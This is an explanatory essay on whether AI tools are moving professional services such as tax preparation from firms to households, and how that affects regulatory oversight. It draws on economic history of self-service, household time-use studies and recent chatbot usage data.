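# Whether AI moves services from firms to user-owned tools, and what that does to oversight

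## What it means for a service to move from a firm to its user

A final service is work that households buy already done, such as a laundered shirt, a train trip or a filed tax return. A service moves from a firm to its user when the user stops buying the finished result and does the work with a tool, as households did when they bought washing machines and stopped sending shirts to the laundry. This is usually called self-service. AI models can now draft contracts, interpret symptoms and work through tax rules, so services that used to need a trained professional could move in the same way. Much of the regulation of both skilled work and AI relies on having a firm to license, inspect or sue, and such a move could remove that firm.

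A household with two wages, some bank interest and a room that it lets out can get its yearly tax return done in four ways. It can pay an accountant, who works out the figures and files the form. It can pay an accountant who uses AI for part of the job, such as sorting receipts or checking whether the rent qualifies for an allowance. One of the adults can do the return with a subscription chatbot such as ChatGPT, which runs on the provider's computers. Or the same adult can use an AI model stored on the family laptop, with the internet switched off until it is time to file.

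In the Journal of Accountancy's *AI loses ground to pros* (2026), Tom Hood of the Association of International Certified Professional Accountants asks whether people would want their taxes done "by AI, by a CPA, or by a CPA with AI" (a CPA is a US certified public accountant). This wording combines two questions. One is who does the work, a firm's staff or the user with a tool. The other is who runs the model, the company that provides it or the person who uses it.

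The accountant's client buys a final service whether or not the accountant uses AI, and wherever that AI runs. The household with the chatbot does its own return, which is self-service, but it pays a firm monthly to use a model the firm runs, and it sends everything it types to the firm's computers. Only the household with the laptop both does the work and runs the model. So evidence that people have started doing their own taxes with AI does not yet show that they will run the AI themselves.

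A household can use a chatbot and still be doing the work itself, just as it does its own laundry when a machine does most of the washing. A better test than how much the model does is whether a firm has undertaken to deliver the finished result. GovTech (2026) noted that when OpenAI published a chart of ChatGPT users' tax questions in 2026, it added a reminder that the chatbot "is not intended to replace professional advice". OpenAI supplies a tool, and the user is responsible for the return. A company that promised a correct, filed return would be selling a final service even if it employed no accountants. This distinction becomes harder to maintain as software does more on a single request. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that software has always had features of both a product and a service, and that AI systems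 become more like services as they become more autonomous.

Oversight depends on both questions because each answer adds or removes a firm that a regulator can reach. An accountant has a professional licence to lose, and one who uses AI is also a "deployer" under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a deployer as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except in a personal non-professional activity. A household doing its own return falls within the exception, so there is no deployer when the work moves to the household. A company that runs the model can refuse a request, keep a record of it or close the account, but no company can do this while the household runs the model on its own laptop. The model's developer may still have duties, since EU law treats anyone who develops a model and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of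 charge, as a "provider". In everyday use, "provider" has a narrower meaning: the company that runs a model and sells or gives access to it.

### Models, weights, hosting and agents

An AI model is a computer program that takes in text, images or other data and produces an output, such as an answer or a prediction. Programmers train a model rather than writing its rules by hand. Training sets the values of the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes as capturing what the model has learned. In practice, the weights are a file. A reporter for Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* found one, named weights.bin, in the Chrome browser's folder on a Mac. It was just over four gigabytes and belongs to Google's small Gemini Nano model. Anyone who has such a file and a strong enough computer can run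 the model.

A model alone is of little use to a taxpayer, who also needs a way to ask it questions and read the answers. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) define a model as the trained weights and the architecture, which is the design that fixes how those numbers combine. They define a system as the model plus other components, including an interface. Recital 97 of the AI Act, reprinted in *AI Act Documents*, draws a similar line. Sun and colleagues screened 896 academic papers, reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, and found that existing definitions are often ambiguous about where a model ends and a system begins. The distinction also arose in a Chinese case about an application called AlienChat. The court convicted the application's developers of producing obscene material but did not fault the underlying model, because components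 of the application had elicited the material.

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it through a website, an app or an API (a channel through which one program sends requests to another). A user-run model runs on hardware that the user owns or rents, so no model provider handles the requests. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models open source, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) distinguishes the two, since most open-weight releases leave out the training data and the training pipeline. The framework also stresses that a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall the copies of an open one.

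The term "open-weight" describes how the developer released a model, not where it runs. A company can install an open-weight model on its own servers and sell subscriptions to it. The model is then a hosted model like any other for the subscribers.

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using software, websites or other tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that it does so with little or no human oversight. A chatbot asked about the let room explains the allowance, while an agent could open the bank statements, add up the rent, fill in the form and send it. EU law does not define the term, and the European Commission applies the ordinary rules for AI systems and general-purpose models to agents. Using an agent can also involve an additional firm. Gabison and Xian distinguish between the company that provides the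 agent, the company that provides the model inside it, and the person who delegates the task. In one of their examples, a policyholder's agent drafts an insurance claim from hospital bills, accident reports and personal emails.

### Five kinds of control

The owner of a washing machine decides when it runs, and the manufacturer does not normally change how it washes after selling it. "User-owned" AI is less simple because ownership splits into control over the weights, hardware, instructions, logs and updates.

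Control over the weights means having a copy that nobody else can withdraw. *Project Greenhouse*, a 2026 paper on building an open AI search agent, cites a disruption from export controls, since lifted, as an example of organisations losing access through decisions outside their control. It also argues that the weights alone may not give an organisation enough control, because it still depends on others upstream. That dependence hardly matters to a household that wants this year's tax return done, but it may matter in five years, when the tax rules have changed and the household's copy is out of date.

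Control over the hardware means being able to start, stop and inspect the machine on which the model runs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) notes that an operator can formally own AI infrastructure but lack the practical ability to observe it and act on it. On home computers, Chrome estimates the speed of the graphics processor, picks a larger or smaller version of Gemini Nano to suit, and downloads it in the background, according to Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025). If free disk space runs low, Chrome deletes the model, even in the middle of a session. Google therefore largely decides which model, if any, is on a laptop that the household owns.

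Instructions are the standing text that an application puts before the user's question, for instance to keep the model to tax matters. Whoever writes them shapes the answers without changing the model's weights. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests that app makers keep instructions on a server, have the app fetch the latest version when it opens, and test changes on a small share of users. The model can then run offline on the user's phone while following instructions that the app maker rewrote the night before.

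Logs are the stored record of what users asked a model and what it answered or did. The user or the provider can hold them, or each can hold a part. According to *How Claude Science works with your data*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, its science app keeps the conversation history and files on the user's computer, and Anthropic receives only the parts of these that the app sends to the model. Much of the worry about using chatbots for taxes also concerns logs. Danny Werfel, who headed the US tax agency from 2023 to 2025, told CBS News that people should never give such models sensitive personal information, and should seek assurances that nobody will harvest or share it for commercial purposes.

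Control over updates means deciding when the model changes. Lewicki, Lee and colleagues (2023) noted in *Out of Context* that AI services can change without their users' knowledge. Some people run models at home partly to avoid this. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, found that members valued avoiding silent updates, working offline, and keeping sensitive data on their own machines. However, people who run their own models have nobody else to fix the models' mistakes.

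A different party can hold each of these. A tax app might run on a phone the household owns, using weights the phone's manufacturer built and replaces and instructions the app's developer writes, while the developer's cloud company keeps the logs. Lewicki and colleagues ranked commercial AI services on a single scale, from platforms where the customer supplies the training data to managed services where the vendor controls nearly everything. That scale was reasonable for services sold mainly to businesses, but it works less well for households because they can have one kind of control without another. Someone who rents a server controls the updates but not the hardware, and the reverse is true of a Chrome user.

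### Four hard cases

The table gives the usual holder of each kind of control in four arrangements that are awkward to classify.

| Arrangement | Weights | Hardware | Instructions | Logs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights on a rented server | User has a copy | Server company | User | User, on the server company's disks | User |
| Agent on the user's computer, hosted model | Provider | User for the agent, provider for the model | Agent's maker and user | Both user and provider | Provider |
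| Phone's built-in model | Manufacturer | User | App maker | User, and the app maker if the app collects them | Manufacturer |
| Worker's personal AI account | Provider | Provider | Provider and worker | Provider and worker | Provider |

Suppose the household's laptop is too slow, so the household rents a server by the hour and loads an open-weight model onto it. The household runs this model, because it chose the weights, decides when to replace them, and sends no requests to a model provider. The server company can switch the machine off, but whether it can read the tax data depends on the set-up, since some hosting encrypts data so that even the host cannot read it. If the household instead paid the same company per question for answers from the same model, the company would be running the model and the model would be hosted, even if the weights and machines were identical.

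Installing an agent on the user's own computer can give the user less ownership than it appears to. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs locally, but the model is hosted, and Anthropic's *Data usage* page states that all prompts and model outputs pass over the network. The program keeps readable transcripts on the user's disk for 30 days by default, while Anthropic retains consumers' data for 30 days, or for five years if they allow its use in improving models. Some business customers can arrange for Anthropic to store nothing. Anthropic and the user share control over what the agent does, because it acts on the user's machine and the user can change some of the safeguards there. For example, before its web tool opens a page, Claude Code sends the site's name to Anthropic, which checks it against a list of blocked sites, but the user can turn that check off in a settings file.

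A phone's built-in model counts as user-run because requests can stay on the handset, but the manufacturer still has some control over it. In February 2026 Apple told developers that its on-device model would change when a person updated to iOS 26.4, and advised them to test their prompts again. The notes for the same month mention new guardrails, the filters that block some content, which Apple had adjusted to block harmless material less often. An owner who wants to keep the old model has to put off the whole system update. The owner therefore runs this model in the sense of controlling who can read the requests, but Apple could make it refuse some kind of request next month.

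A junior accountant might use a personal account to paste a client's papers into a chatbot. The service has not moved to the client, since the firm's staff still do the work and the model is hosted. But the employer lacks the record it could have kept under an organisation's account. Anthropic's *API and data retention* page describes a tool that captures transcripts of sessions on workers' machines and stores them for six years by default. If the accountant uses Claude Code through a personal account, a setting chosen at home determines whether Anthropic keeps the client's figures for 30 days or five years.

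It is also uncertain who the deployer is. The EU exception depends on the activity, and preparing a client's return is professional work whichever account the employee uses, so the exception probably does not apply. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) lists this exception among the limits of the Act's definitions that need close reading. It is harder to determine whether the employee used the system under the firm's authority or only their own. A firm that had banned personal accounts would have a better case that the use was not under its authority than a firm that knowingly tolerated them.

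## Why households stopped buying some services and did the work themselves

In the twentieth century, families in rich countries replaced laundries with washing machines, buses with cars, and counter service with self-service supermarkets. Firms continued to provide law, medicine and accountancy, and those services grew. Anyone who expects AI to move skilled work to its users needs to explain why households took over some services and not others. The best explanations come from a long debate over whether rich countries were becoming service economies.

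### Bell's forecast and Gershuny's reply

In the early 1970s, the American sociologist Daniel Bell forecast that services would come to dominate rich countries. Gershuny (2005), in *What do we do in Post-industrial Society?*, reduces the forecast to two premises and a conclusion. The first premise is that richer households spend a larger share of their income on services. The second is that technical change raises output per worker on farms and in factories, but not in services. The conclusion is that workers no longer needed on farms and in factories will find jobs in services, and service workers will become the largest and eventually the dominant class.

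Bell knew that "services" covered very different things. In a passage that Gershuny quotes at length in *Towards a Service Economy?* (1978), Bell described growth in stages. Transport and utilities expanded first, then distribution, finance and insurance, then restaurants, travel and entertainment, with health and education as the services most fundamental to a good life.

Jonathan Gershuny, a British sociologist, rejected the premise that people buy more services as they get richer. They may want more travel, clean clothes and music, but they need not buy more train tickets, laundry services or concert seats. They can buy a car, a washing machine and a record player, and do the rest themselves. In *Service Employment and Material Production*, Gershuny (1978) found that employment was moving towards services while household purchases were moving away from them. He explained the apparent contradiction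 by distinguishing service jobs from services that households buy. A doctor who looks after safety in a car factory has a service job, but the household buys a car.

In *El futuro del empleo en el sector servicios*, the Spanish translation of a 1987 essay, Gershuny explains the switch with the second premise, which the economist William Baumol called the cost disease. If output per worker rises by 3 percent a year in factories and not at all in laundries, factory wages rise by 3 percent a year. Laundry workers expect the same rise because their neighbours are getting it, and the laundry can pay for it only by charging more. At that pace, the price of a laundered shirt doubles relative to the price of a washing machine in about 24 years, and more families buy the machine.

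Bell's premises are therefore in tension. If services lag in productivity, they become expensive, and households will keep buying them only if they have no good substitute. Gershuny thought substitutes had appeared for simple services that involve little interaction, such as washing and local transport. Education and medicine had no such substitutes, at least until shortly before 1987, so people paid the higher price, directly or through taxes.

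Gershuny later described this in terms of "chains of provision". A chain is the whole sequence of paid work, unpaid work and consumption that satisfies a want. For clean clothes, one chain starts with the workers who make the washing machine and supply the electricity, continues with someone at home loading the machine and hanging out the washing, and ends with wearing the clothes. Using a laundry is another chain, with more paid work and less unpaid work. National accounts mostly record only the paid part. When a family buys a washing machine instead of using a laundry, the accounts record spending on a good in place of a service, but not the washing done at home.

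### What British time diaries show

Gershuny measured every link of these chains in minutes. Nationally representative samples of British adults had kept diaries in 1961, 1983–4 and 2000–1. Each survey covered between about 8,400 and 15,800 days. Gershuny divided the 1,440 minutes of the average adult's day among wants such as food, shelter and education, and used industry statistics to estimate how much paid labour went into the things people bought. The averages include weekends and people without jobs, so the paid working day looks short.

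| Minutes per adult per day | 1961 | 1983 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All paid work | 281 | 186 | 205 |
| All unpaid work | 196 | 222 | 224 |
| Unpaid: cooking, cleaning and other basic housework | 159 | 154 | 147 |
| Unpaid: childcare and home leisure | 12 | 20 | 24 |
| Unpaid: shopping and related travel | 25 | 47 | 52 |
| Paid: shops and out-of-home leisure | 27 | 19 | 18 |
| Paid: professionals in medicine and education | 12 | 14 | 24 |

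Between 1961 and 2001 paid work fell by 76 minutes and unpaid work rose by 28. The other 48 minutes went to leisure and sleep. Even if all the extra unpaid work replaced paid work, which the diaries cannot show, well under half of the lost paid time moved into the home. Paid work fell sharply until 1983, a year of mass unemployment in Britain, and then partly recovered. Unpaid work hardly changed after 1983.

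Shopping accounts for nearly all of the net rise in unpaid work. Gershuny attributes this to the self-service supermarket. Retailers cut their costs by having customers drive to larger and more distant shops, take the goods off the shelves and queue to pay. Black and Spain write in *How self-service happened* that British shops had no self-service before 1942, and they question the common assumption that shoppers naturally liked it. Unlike the switch to home laundry, where families decided to buy washing machines, the switch to self-service was the retailers' decision, and they stayed in business afterwards.

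The diaries give less support to the explanation based on household machines. Basic housework took 12 minutes less in 2001 than in 1961, partly because families had fewer children. If households were taking laundry and cleaning back from firms in these years, the machines must have saved at least as much time as those tasks added. Households may also have taken back much of this work before the first diary.

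*More Work for Mother* (1983), by the American historian of technology Ruth Schwartz Cowan, offers an explanation for why forty years of better appliances saved only twelve minutes. Cowan found that appliances took away much of the heaviest labour in American homes but left housewives working about as many hours as before. Standards rose, and families changed their clothes and sheets more often once washing became easier. Housewives also took over tasks that laundresses, servants, delivery men, husbands and children had once done.

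Owning a machine also brings work that a laundry's customers never had. *Working to consume* (Glucksmann, 2013) lists the jobs that surround a washing machine: comparing models, arranging delivery, altering the plumbing, learning the controls, maintaining the machine and eventually disposing of it. People can pay others to do some of this, such as a plumber to connect the machine. Small companies now assemble flat-pack furniture, a service that exists only because furniture makers stopped providing it. A household that stops buying one service can therefore start buying several smaller ones.

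### A model of when households switch

Gershuny's account explains why households might switch but gives no rule for which services move and when. The economists Francisco Buera and Joseph Kaboski supplied one in *Scale and the Origins of Structural Change* (2008). In their model, the decision depends mainly on how many people need to share a piece of equipment to use it fully.

They assume that people have a long list of separate wants, each of which a household either satisfies or does not. A household with clean clothes gains nothing from having them washed again, so extra income goes on new wants further down the list, which are more complex and take more labour to satisfy.

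A household can satisfy a want by doing the work itself or by buying the service. The home version gives a satisfaction of 1 and the bought version gives γ, a number between 0 and 1. The home version is worth more because the household can do things its own way. A driver leaves when they like and goes door to door, while a bus passenger keeps to the timetable and sits next to strangers.

Whether a firm or a household does the work, it needs equipment, such as a washing machine for laundry. The equipment is specific to one service, and nobody can buy a fraction of it. It costs p_M q, where q is the quantity needed and p_M is its price, and at full capacity it can serve n customers. A firm spreads the cost over all n customers, so each pays p_M q/n. A household that buys its own machine pays the full p_M q and leaves it idle most of the week.

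The model gives firms and households the same machine and the same speed of work, and values the household's time at the market wage. Labour therefore costs the same either way and drops out of the comparison. Buying the service saves p_M q − p_M q/n, which is the same as p_M q(1 − 1/n). To compare this sum of money with satisfaction, Buera and Kaboski multiply it by μ, the extra satisfaction that a household would get from one more unit of income. The household buys the service when

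μ[p_M q(1 − 1/n)] > 1 − γ

People use a laundry when they value the money they save by sharing its machines more than the convenience of washing at home. Otherwise they buy a machine.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a washing machine costs £100 a year over its life and can serve 20 households. Sharing it saves each household £95 a year. Let γ be 0.7, so that washing at home is worth an extra 0.3 in satisfaction, and let μ be 0.005 per pound. The left side is then 0.005 × 95, about 0.48, which is more than 0.3, so the household uses the laundry. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

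| Case | Machine, per year | Households sharing (n) | μ | Left side | Right side | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £100 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.48 | 0.30 | Laundry |
| Machine gets cheaper | £40 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.19 | 0.30 | Home |
| Household gets richer | £100 | 20 | 0.0025 | 0.24 | 0.30 | Home |
| Machine serves only two | £100 | 2 | 0.005 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Home |

A richer household switches because another pound matters less to it, so the same £95 saving no longer makes up for the trip to the laundry. Extra customers soon add little to the saving. Going from 2 households to 20 raises it from £50 to £95, but going from 20 to 200 adds only £4.50. Once a machine can serve a few dozen people, the household's choice depends mainly on the price of owning one and leaving it idle.

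Buera and Kaboski use this condition to explain why some services left the home and later came back. People first washed clothes by hand, which needed no expensive equipment. Powered machines cost too much for one family when they appeared, so washing moved to firms that could keep them in use. As productivity rose, the machines became easier for a family to afford, and washing returned to the home in mechanised form. Cooking needs only small equipment, so it could stay in the home as the gas range replaced the wood stove. Railways need so much equipment that sharing it is far cheaper than each household owning its own.

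The model treats each want as all or nothing, so it cannot account for Cowan's finding that families washed more once washing became easier. It also assumes that either a firm does the work on shared equipment or a household does it on its own equipment. A launderette fits neither case, because customers do the washing themselves on shared machines that a firm owns. A household that does its tax return with a hosted chatbot is in much the same position.

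### Transport, laundry and shops

The American record broadly fits the condition. The 2012 version of Buera and Kaboski's *Scale and the Origins of Structural Change* compares the use of several services with the spread of the goods that could replace them. The use of railways, trams and buses grew, then declined as car ownership spread. Laundries and dry cleaners also grew, then declined as families bought washers and dryers, though the number of domestic servants fell throughout.

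Food shops, ice dealers and fuel merchants also grew, then declined as refrigerators, freezers, electricity and central heating reached more homes. A family with a refrigerator did not need ice deliveries and could shop once a week, so it had less use for a corner grocer.

Together these examples make up 75 percent of the service industries that declined in the United States between 1950 and 2000. That is strong evidence about why services shrink, but it covers only the industries that shrank, so it doesn't show how common shrinking was. The evidence on timing is also weaker than evidence of cause. Cars spread while buses declined, but suburbs were growing too, and each of these changes encouraged the others. Buera and Kaboski call the pattern suggestive because they have no comparable long series for other countries.

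Buera and Kaboski's data on household work also fit this account. The time Americans spent on it rose between 1900 and 1950, while families were buying more manufactured goods, and fell afterwards. They also cite research by Neville Francis and Valerie Ramey that links the spread of appliances to more household labour, because households took over baking and laundry from firms. Cowan similarly argues that households spend part of the time a machine saves on work they used to pay someone else to do.

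### Why services kept growing

Services grew as a share of the American economy even as households replaced some of them with machines. They made up about 60 percent of output in 1950, and *The Rise of Services* (Buera, Kaboski and Zhao, 2013) puts the share at 65 percent in 1965 and about 81 percent in 2010.

Gershuny attributed the growth in services to those that firms sell to other firms. In the 1987 essay, Gershuny wrote that services had been taking a falling share of household spending in most developed countries. In the United States, however, that share rose. *The Rise of the Service Economy* (Buera and Kaboski, 2009) found that services' share of American consumption grew even more between 1950 and 2000 than their share of output. Rising prices explain part of this, but the quantity of services consumed also grew faster than the quantity of goods. Even without health care and education,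 where governments pay much of the bill, services' share of consumption rose by about 8 percentage points.

The 2009 paper then divides service industries by the education of their workers. Industries with few college-educated workers lost share in output and roughly held their share of consumption. All of the growth came from industries with many college-educated workers, including higher education, law, banking, accountancy and health care. So Gershuny was largely right about the services that households had taken over, but wrong to expect them to take over the rest. The British diaries show the same split. The paid time of professionals in medicine and education rose from 12 to 24 minutes per adult per day, while paid time in shops and out-of-home leisure fell by a third over the same forty years.

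Buera and Kaboski's explanation is that advanced skills are specialised. An accountant is much faster than other people at tax returns but no faster at mending a tap. People can therefore use an expert skill at home only if they have it themselves. In the laundry example, labour cost the same at home and at the firm, but the costs differ when a job needs a scarce skill, because an expert needs far fewer hours.

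Someone who earns £20 an hour and needs ten hours to do a tax return gives up £200 worth of time (these numbers are again invented). An accountant who charges £60 an hour and needs two hours costs £120, so hiring one saves £80. For someone who earns £40 an hour, it saves £280. Higher pay makes people more likely to hire an accountant, but in the laundry example a higher income made them more likely to buy the machine, so the same family can sensibly stop using the laundry and start using an accountant in the same year.

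On this account, as people got richer, they wanted more complex things that took more skill to produce, such as legal advice and specialist medicine. They also became more skilled, so they gave up more in wages for each hour they spent on amateur work. College-educated Americans earned 125 percent of the average high-school graduate's wage in 1950 and more than 200 percent by 2000, even though there were far more of them.

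Some services also grew in scale. The average American service establishment employed 70 percent more people in 1998 than in 1947, while goods-producing establishments got smaller. Industries whose establishments grew also tended to increase their share of the national wage bill, even after Buera and Kaboski controlled for workers' education. In the model, a larger n, the number of customers who share a machine, makes sharing more attractive and keeps work with firms. But the number of employees is only an indirect measure of n, and Buera and Kaboski say they have no theory of why scale increased.

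Buera and colleagues tried to measure how much each cause contributed. They fitted a model to the American economy of 1965 and to later changes in wages, schooling, prices and establishment size, but left out the growth in services to test whether the model would reproduce it. The model predicted a service share of 80.9 percent in 2010, and the actual share was 81.3 percent. They then ran the model without each cause in turn, and again with each cause alone.

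| Cause | Share of the rise in services it accounts for |
|---|---|
| Technical change that favours skilled workers | 59 to 79 percent |
| Larger scale of service firms | 29 to 40 percent |
| Demand for more complex services as incomes rise | 24 to 33 percent |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the causes reinforce each other and because another change worked against them. Productivity grew faster in manufacturing than in services, which made household equipment relatively cheaper and led households to do more of the work themselves. On its own, this would have cut the service share by 11 percentage points, though Buera and colleagues accept that their assumptions may exaggerate the effect. Another model would divide the growth differently. Still, these results suggest that Gershuny's process never stopped, and that households kept gaining reasons to do things themselves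 while the value of skill and scale grew faster.

### The scale of the equipment and the scarcity of the skill

The 2013 paper puts both reasons for hiring a firm into one condition, which in words is

μ × (saving on equipment + saving on labour) ≥ 1 − γ

The saving on equipment is the same as before. The saving on labour is the value of the time the household would spend on the job minus what the firm pays its workers to do it. A service stays with firms while the two savings together are worth more than the convenience of doing it at home, so a large enough saving on either equipment or labour can keep it there.

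Households can now do their own laundry because a washing machine is cheap and almost anyone can use one. Train travel takes little skill from the passenger, but a railway is too expensive for one family to buy. Surgery requires both expensive equipment and a skilled surgeon. The only equipment a household with two wages and a let room needs for its tax return is a computer, which it probably owns already, so almost the only reason to hire an accountant is skill.

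Some skilled work has nevertheless moved into the home. Buera and Kaboski give the examples of checking blood pressure, measuring blood sugar and even kidney dialysis. Patients could do this work without a nurse's training because manufacturers built devices small enough for one person to own and simple enough to use after some instruction. These devices reduced the savings from both sharing equipment and relying on specialists. In 2005 Gershuny expected a similar change in consultations, predicting that by 2020 video links to "live providers or simulacra" might replace some face-to-face ones. A video call with a doctor is still a final service, but a convincing simulated doctor could let patients do the work themselves with a tool.

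Households would do their own tax returns if AI supplied enough of an accountant's skill that hiring one saved them much less work. Whether they would also run the model themselves depends on how much they would save by sharing a firm's computers, because a computer powerful enough for a good model may be expensive and sit idle for most of the year.

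## Whether AI is moving professional work to users

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at the University of Oxford, argues that AI is starting to do to law and medicine what the washing machine did to laundries. People ask a chatbot about matters they would once have taken to a professional, and do in their own time work that someone used to be paid to do. There is good evidence that many people ask chatbots such questions, but much less that professionals have lost clients as a result.

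### Frey's argument

In *This Is Why You're Drowning in Busywork*, a New York Times essay, Frey (2026) describes trying to catch a rat in the garden. Instead of calling an exterminator, Frey asked ChatGPT and set a cage trap baited with meat, which the rat ignored. AI gives people some of the skill they used to buy, so they spend their own time trying to do the job themselves.

According to Frey, nobody properly counts the time people spend doing work they would otherwise pay a professional to do. People notice the accountant's fee they saved but rarely the evening they spent doing the accountant's work, and labour statistics cover only paid hours. Each task seems small, so people can become overloaded without noticing. Meanwhile, paid work shrinks, and professionals may become hard to find, as bank branches with tellers have.

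Machines have often made a service cheaper without reducing the number of people who provide it. In *AI automation anxiety*, a Financial Times column, Frey considers it premature for optimists to take reassurance from bank tellers, who kept their jobs after cash machines arrived. As AI Directory summarises the column, cash machines lowered the cost of serving customers, so banks could serve more of them and still needed tellers. Online and mobile banking then let customers deposit cheques and send money without visiting a branch. Frey concludes that the number of jobs depends more on whether customers still need the worker than on whether a machine can do the work.

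This argument could be only partly right. Chatbots might help people take on new tasks and still leave them with more free time, or people might use chatbots for many tasks they would never have paid anyone to do.

### Household time online

If AI is giving people more busywork, households that adopt it should spend more time on chores and less on leisure. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked for such changes in the browsing records of over 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. The records come from Comscore, which tracks web use on the home computers of people who agree to it in return for benefits such as free software. The main analysis compares 2022 with 2024 for 42,886 households.

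People may take up ChatGPT when their lives change, so comparing users with non-users would mislead. Someone who loses a job, for example, might start using it for cover letters and spend longer on job sites. Blank and colleagues therefore predicted adoption from what each household did online in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They had a language model list five main activities for each website and mark those that ChatGPT could help with. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites with at least four marked activities. Among households of similar age and income in the same metropolitan area, those with exposure one standard deviation higher were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have tried ChatGPT by the end of 2024. The researchers attribute to ChatGPT only the changes in browsing that match this predicted adoption.

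Blank and colleagues also sorted websites by purpose. "Productive" sites include those for education, job search, shopping and health, while "leisure" sites include games, films and social media. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting ChatGPT on time spent on each kind of site, with ranges calculated from the t-statistics in the paper.

| Browsing on home computers | Time multiplied by | 95 percent range |
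|---|---|---|
| All sites | 3.5 | 1.3 to 9.5 |
| Leisure sites | 4.5 | 1.1 to 18.5 |
| Productive sites | 1.0 | 0.4 to 2.8 |
| Mixed-purpose sites | 0.75 | 0.2 to 2.6 |

The central estimates are evidence against overload, since leisure browsing rose and productive browsing stayed the same. But the ranges are so wide that productive time could have fallen by more than half or nearly tripled. The evidence is stronger for a change in how browsing time was divided. Leisure's share rose by about 31 percentage points, and the share spent on productive sites fell by about 21.

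The main finding, that ChatGPT made productive tasks 76 to 176 percent more efficient, is an inference, because the records show how long people browsed but not what they got done. Blank and colleagues used rainy weather, which keeps people indoors, to estimate how households normally divide extra time online. When total browsing rises by 10 percent, productive browsing rises by about 9 percent and leisure browsing by about 14 percent. Based on that pattern, the large rise in leisure browsing after people adopted ChatGPT should have come with a near tripling of productive browsing. Productive browsing barely changed, and the researchers attribute the difference to ChatGPT making productive tasks faster. This implies an efficiency gain of about 175 percent. The estimate is smaller under other assumptions, such as that ChatGPT also improves leisure browsing. A task that used to take an hour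 would take 34 minutes at the low end and 22 at the high end.

If households spent the same time on productive tasks and worked about twice as fast, they got about twice as much done. That would fit Frey's claim that people are taking on more tasks, but not the claim that the tasks are overloading them. The inference is uncertain, because Blank and colleagues think households spent the time they saved on leisure. But productive browsing did not fall, so the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, perhaps time on phones, television or sleep.

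The study cannot test this because it does not cover phone use or anything people do offline. It also ends in December 2024, when only 16 percent of the households had ever opened ChatGPT on a home computer and agents could not yet do much of a household's paperwork.

The study also doesn't show whether anyone stopped paying a professional. In the half-hours around ChatGPT use, about 80 percent of browsing time went to productive sites. But when the study compared this browsing with that of similar households that never used ChatGPT, the 30 sites that stood out most were mainly for search, schoolwork, writing and job searches, and none was a tax, legal or medical service.

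### Replacing professionals and serving new users

Records of what people ask chatbots give more direct evidence about professional work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) classified a sample of conversations up to July 2025, when about a tenth of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT. The share of messages unrelated to paid work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. Frey cites the study as evidence that people seek practical guidance on matters a professional might once have handled, such as health, repairs and money. Practical guidance was the largest topic, at about 28 percent of messages, but more than a third of it was tutoring and teaching.

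In a larger and newer study, *Google’s AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) analysed 14.65 million interactions with Google's Gemini models from two weeks in April 2026. Over 86 percent of the conversations with Google's chatbot and AI search were unrelated to paid work. Iscenko and colleagues also compared each topic's share of Americans' conversations with its share of their time, using the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey*, in which people record how they spent a day. Government services and civic duties, which include paying taxes and renewing licences, took up almost 20 times as large a share of conversations as of time. For professional and personal care services, which include doctors, lawyers and banks, the share was more than seven times as large.

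These ratios show where people want help, but they compare conversations with minutes. People spend very little time renewing licences, so a modest number of questions produces a high ratio. Iscenko and colleagues found that about half of the medical, legal, financial and government conversations took place outside nine-to-five working hours, and suggest that AI in effect keeps these offices open at night. But if people are awake for 16 hours a day, questions spread evenly over the waking hours of a week would fall outside office hours 64 percent of the time.

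Frey reports that by January 2026 more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health, including symptoms, medical bills and disputes with insurers. Frey also reports that roughly one in four Americans used AI to help file their taxes. That help could range from explaining one term to preparing the whole return, and many Americans already filed their own returns with software before chatbots existed.

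Three different changes could produce the same figures.

| What the user does | Example | Direct effect on paid professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Stops hiring a professional | A household drops its accountant and does its return with a chatbot | Falls |
| Gets help they would never have paid for | A tenant who cannot afford a lawyer asks about an eviction notice | None |
| Prepares for a paid visit | A patient asks about test results before seeing a doctor | Could rise or fall |

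Frey's examples include all three. The exterminator lost a job, though only until the trap failed. A family used Claude to find duplicate charges and coding errors in a hospital bill and cut it from $195,000 to under $33,000, but Frey says the family might not otherwise have had access to such help. The Financial Times column mentions patients who use AI to understand test results before an appointment. Only the exterminator's case clearly shows work moving from a paid professional to a user.

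Much of the government paperwork in the Google data probably belongs in the second row of the table. *Unpaid Work in the AI Age* (Coyle, 2026) cites the journalist Annie Lowrey's estimate that Americans spend six working days a year dealing with government bureaucracy. Households mostly do this work themselves already, so a chatbot that speeds it up saves them time without replacing a professional. Coyle, a Cambridge economist who advised on the Google study, also gives an example of possible replacement. A British high-street lawyer might charge £12,000 to obtain probate and administer a dead parent's estate, and AI models can increasingly do much of the paperwork for free.

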